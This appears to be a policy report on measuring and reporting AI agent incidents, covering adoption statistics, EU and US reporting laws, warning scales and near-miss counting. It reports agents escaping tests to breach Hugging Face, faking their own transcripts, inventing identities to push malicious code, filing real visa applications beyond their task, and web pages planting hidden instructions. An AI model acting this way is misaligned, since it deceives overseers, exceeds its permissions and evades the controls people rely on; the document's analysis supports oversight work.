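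The only regular series is therefore the least direct measure of exposure, since the figures that come closest to measuring it are published least regularly. Anthropic has since published a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, which found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. But no outside body collects such data from all the large developers.

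### What a clean record proves

Adoption figures also help people interpret a lack of incidents. Suppose an agent has completed a million sessions without a serious incident. If each session independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance of a clean record over n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out with 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

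(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes a million sessions without a serious incident, the rule of three in statistics puts the 95% upper bound on its incident rate at about 3 per million. If people then use the agent for a billion sessions a year, that record is still compatible with about 3,000 serious incidents a year.

The 3,000 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But if the true rate were one per million, a million sessions would pass without an incident 37% of the time, and a billion sessions would produce about 1,000 incidents. To be 95% confident of no more than one serious incident a year at a billion sessions a year, the developer would need three billion sessions without one.

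The calculation assumes that someone notices every incident, which is unlikely. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for recording AI incidents, and that developers of open-weight models can't easily observe what goes wrong because the models run on other people's computers. If people notice only one serious incident in ten, a clean record is consistent with up to ten times as many, or 30,000 a year.

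It also assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones. Suppose serious incidents can happen only in sessions where the agent can do something irreversible, and these made up 1% of the first million. The record then contains only 10,000 relevant sessions, and the bound for them is 3 in 10,000. If the agent can do something irreversible in 10% of next year's billion sessions, the ceiling is again 30,000 serious incidents, even if every incident comes to light. With both problems together, it is 300,000. Stein's finding that more downloads now go to action tools suggests that this kind of change is already happening. A new model weakens the record further, since the old sessions are only indirect evidence of how it behaves.

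Clean records still have value. A billion sessions without a serious incident would be good evidence that such incidents are rare in ordinary use, which no laboratory test could establish. Ten thousand sessions without one would prove very little, so readers need adoption figures to judge a clean record. They also need them to interpret incident reports. If reports double while sessions triple, the average session has become safer, although the public suffers more harm in total.

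### Which risks adoption can foretell

Whether a rise in adoption is a useful warning depends on how the harm comes about.

| Risk | Warning from adoption | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in ordinary use | Good | Unsupervised sessions in which the agent can do something irreversible |
| Attackers tricking other people's agents | Good | Agents that read the open web and can also send money or data |
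| Dependence | Good | Hours of use, and how many critical organisations rely on the same model |
| Many agents interacting | Fair, as nobody knows the danger point | Share of transactions that agents carry out |
| Misuse by a few people | Poor | Tests of what attackers can do, and early attacks |
| Breaches before release | None | Records inside the companies |

Accidents are the simplest case. The expected number of accidents is the number of sessions multiplied by the accident rate, so if use doubles and the rate stays the same, expected accidents double. Stein mentions agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which was possible only because they had tools for irreversible actions.

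Adoption also matters when criminals attack through agents that belong to someone else. A web page can contain hidden instructions that make a visiting agent leak data or transfer money. Each new agent that reads the web and can make payments is another possible target.

The number of users is a poor measure of dependence, even though dependence grows almost by definition with adoption. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A firm whose programmers work that way would have far more trouble coping with an outage than one whose executives use AI for an hour and a half a week. Dependence is also more dangerous when many organisations rely on one model, because a single bad update can cause failures in all of them at once. Some regulators already monitor how far critical organisations depend on a few models.

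When many agents interact, the danger can grow faster than adoption, because doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. For example, agents could cause a bank run. Suppose a bank can pay out 10% of its deposits in a day, and agents built on the same model all withdraw their owners' money on hearing the same rumour. The bank survives the day if agents control 5% of deposits, but not if they control 15%. A regulator who tracked that share would see the danger coming, perhaps years ahead. The real threshold would be below 10%, by an unknown amount, because people would start withdrawing too. Stein says that such risks remain mostly theoretical and calls for models of each sector to locate these thresholds. The Bank of England has made a sensible start by working with the AI Security Institute on monitoring agents' tools.

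Misuse by a few people hardly shows up in adoption figures because, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, attackers needn't wait for organisations to adopt anything. To protect privacy, Anthropic's method also leaves out any use shared by only a few customers. Stein suggests watching downloads of tools with an obvious criminal use, such as password crackers. This might reveal a broad change in crime, but the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 relied on general-purpose tools that honest programmers also use. Attackers can also run open models on their own computers. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Such a worm would leave no trace in a developer's usage data.

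Public adoption figures give no warning of breaches that happen before release, but a company testing an agent can measure its own internal exposure. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Those figures come from employees' ordinary work. Before a test run, a developer could record the equivalent figures: how many agents will be running, which of them can reach the internet, and how many a person will be watching.

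## Reporting rules and warning scales

Developers can keep such records to themselves unless a law requires them to report what they find. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require reports of some incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. All three reporting requirements apply mainly to harm that has already happened.

### What the laws count as an incident

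The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis from a legal research institute, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
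- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

SB 53 requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third category covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

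Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois copied this definition word for word. The deadlines differ.

| Rule | Who reports | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" |
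| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Companies that signed it | Not always, since it adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Yes, except for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours |

The deadlines in days or hours run from when the company learns of the incident, so they don't require a company to look for incidents. OpenAI found three of its June cases only in August or September, and a 72-hour limit would not have started until then. LawAI therefore wants California to also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

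### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

California's SB 53 probably did not require a report of the breach. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law's catastrophic risks include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach was therefore the kind of event the law covers, but it killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

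The remaining category, deception, has three elements. On the first, Arnold and Llerena found it arguable in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, but the case is stronger now that investigators have found agents faking their own transcripts. The second, that the test wasn't designed to elicit the behaviour, is arguably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking and not deception. The third, a material increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to show. The developer must judge how much the incident matters before reporting it, although regulators need the report to make that judgment. State officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

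Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

A report was probably due in the EU, though not on the wording of the AI Act alone. Of the harms in the Act's definition, only harm to property plausibly fits, and according to LawAI, "property" there seems to mean physical objects. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI products with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they later added rules for general-purpose models. But the Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission alone enforces these rules. The Commission's examples include a model copying out its own weights, from which LawAI infers that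 a model can be the attacker as well as the target.

The Act also generally covers only models that a company has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the attacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part, was released publicly on 9 July. If a future breach involved only unreleased models, a company could argue that it didn't have to report it. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, so the Code's five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. It did not report the RubyGems breach, and LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear what the duty covers.

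Even a prompt report to California would not have led Anthropic or Google to look for the breaches they had not yet noticed. SB 53 requires a developer to give only the date, the reason the incident is reportable, whether the model was in internal use, and a brief description of what happened. The state can't pass reports on to other developers exposed to the same failure, and the public gets an anonymized annual summary.

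### Acting before anyone confirms harm

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compared the reporting rules in place by April 2026 and found that most triggers require confirmed harm. The only exception they found was SB 53's deception category. They argue that waiting for harm is a mistake when the developer sees the dangerous event but not its consequences. For example, a company may see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next.

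They propose three conditions that together justify acting before harm:

1. There is only a short time in which to intervene.
2. Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
3. Nobody can see both how the danger arises and the harm that results.

Countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues want similar automatic triggers for reporting when a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when model weights are stolen, and when a developer loses control of a model.

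The smallpox rule works because smallpox no longer occurs in nature. A confirmed case has almost no innocent explanation, so the likelihood ratio is very large and the warning is both early and strong. Stolen weights are similar because they are also rare and hard to explain innocently. This kind of rule suits loss of control less well, because agents now get around their limits fairly often and usually do little damage.

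The Hugging Face breach meets two of the three conditions. The attack lasted only days, and for much of that time nobody connected the intruder Hugging Face saw with the odd behaviour OpenAI saw in a test. But severe, irreversible harm was unlikely. The conditions therefore support an automatic alarm more strongly for weapons help and stolen weights than for every escaped agent.

Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to ten real incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents warranted international coordination, including the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, two warranted a milder alert, and three warranted no international response. One of those three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which did not pass the first step of the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A rule that does not require confirmed harm can still lead to late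 action if it requires confirmed causation, which often takes an investigation. Gomez and colleagues did not test the three conditions on cases chosen by outsiders, and other assessors might classify some of the ten differently.

California may soon change its law. Newsom has ordered state officials to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI recommends making certain events reportable whenever they happen, including theft of unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and a model getting around its developer's controls. It would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the July prototype exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold.

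Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the agent that one of its teams saw using the internet without permission on about 26 May. With a 15-day deadline, the state would have known by 10 June, eight days before the breach of the Medicare portal and 31 days before the attack on Hugging Face. But someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise the event as reportable.

### A scale that combines research and incidents

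*AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, uses a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven signs that an AI system may be escaping control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The institute calls a sign an "indicator" while it is theoretical and an "indication" once someone has documented it. Its scale has five warning levels above Level 0, which is normal operation.

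| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale and few ways to contain it |

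On this scale, a laboratory finding can raise concern before anyone is hurt, and the level rises further as the evidence gets closer to ordinary life. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated the breaches involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including those in AISI's tests, at Level 2. It gave this rating because the agents had reached real systems and the cases shared one sign, unauthorised acquisition of resources.

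The same scale can be read in other ways. The incidents all happened during tests, which suggests Level 1. But in the case that worried the institute most, an agent in AISI's tests invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. The institute identified three signs in that case, which is part of its description of Level 4. The published summary doesn't make clear whether a case needs every feature of Level 4 or only one. Level 2 is a sensible compromise, but a law could not rely on a scale that allows anything from Level 1 to Level 4 for the same events.

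The order of the levels is also questionable. It is based on the assumption that danger moves from the laboratory to real use, but the worst breaches of 2026 came from models that developers were still testing. The summary also lists no measures to take at any level, since the institute left detailed advice on reducing the risk to later publications, so for now the scale doesn't commit anyone to act.

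### The US definition of a near miss

On 16 October three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the NSA) set out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no harm results. The National Law Review gives the companion definition of a near miss, an event that stopped short of an incident although the risk of one was imminent or could reasonably have been foreseen.

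This draws the line between a near miss and an incident earlier than usual. An agent that escapes has caused an incident even if it damages nothing. A near miss is closer to an agent that finds a weakness and gives up. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, this happened at OpenAI, where earlier models found the weakness that the July agents later used to escape, but abandoned the attempt.

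A case that Anthropic disclosed in October shows how much wider the US definition is than the European and Californian ones. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The case would be hard to fit into either law's definition, but it is clearly a control incident under the US practices.

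Under the practices, a company should also respond to an incident by automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. It should restart only after checking that its new controls would have caught the problem, for example by replaying what the agent did. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after its second alert in July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. A replay might have shown that the repairs were not enough, but only if staff had known which behaviour to replay.

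But companies can ignore the practices without breaking any law. The agencies ask companies to share near misses voluntarily, after meeting their legal duties. A White House task force has said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and in October it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in court.

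The definition also leaves out agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions, because it treats those actions as instructed. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security executive, treats this as a blind spot. Separating these cases from control incidents makes sense for finding causes, since an agent that breaks rules on its own needs a different fix from one that an attacker has tricked. But a count limited to control incidents would miss a risk that grows with adoption.

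### What a count of near misses can prove

Near misses are more common than serious breaches, so a developer can notice a change in their rate sooner. Suppose a developer normally records 10 near misses a month and one serious breach about every five months, and wants to know whether a new model has doubled both rates. If events are independent, a month with 20 near misses is 2²⁰e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 48 times as likely if the rates have doubled as if they haven't. A month with one serious breach is only 2e⁻⁰·² ≈ 1.6 times as likely. Someone who initially thought there was a 5% chance that the rates had doubled should raise that to about 71% after the month with 20 near misses, but only to about 8% after the month with one breach.

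This result depends on people reporting the same events in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that staff have begun to report twice as many events for some reason other than increased danger, such as a new rule or a frightening news story. The likelihood ratio then falls from 48 to about 3.7, and the 5% estimate rises only to 16%. The strength of a near-miss count therefore depends mostly on stable definitions. A rising count is least reliable as a sign of increased danger in the first year after a new reporting rule.

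The calculation also assumes that near misses and serious breaches have the same causes. If capable agents become better at hiding, the number of recorded near misses could fall while the danger grows. And when hundreds of agents share one trick, as they did in July, their escapes are not independent. Gomez and colleagues point to EU rules that require financial firms to combine computer failures with the same root cause into one incident. A similar rule for agents would prevent one night's escapes from being counted as 700 separate warnings. It would also catch thousands of small harms that share a cause but each fall below the reporting threshold.

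### What over-reporting would cost

The number of reports depends heavily on which events must be reported. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. AISI counted a broader set of events, and it had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Suppose a developer makes a million test runs a year and each report takes ten hours to write and read. It would file about 43 reports at Anthropic's rate, a few months' work for one person, and about 82,000 at AISI's rate, full-time work for about 410 people.

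Even so, a report costs far less than a breach. If a report takes ten hours of work costing $1,500, reporting pays for itself when one report in about 3,300 prevents a $5 million breach. Weak evidence is therefore enough to justify writing a report, though not pausing a model. The greater danger of over-reporting is that nobody reads the reports carefully, so the one that matters gets no more attention than the other 82,000. Arnold and Llerena suggest combining less urgent events into periodic reports and requiring a fast response only for the most severe, with a simple notice first and the details later.

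A duty to report problems can also discourage companies from looking for them. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reporting less burdensome. LawAI suggests shielding companies from penalties when they report, as aviation regulators do. This protection would matter most for near misses, because outsiders rarely discover them and a company that keeps quiet is unlikely to be caught. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI drew partly on the company's own disclosures.

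Few governments have such arrangements yet. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.
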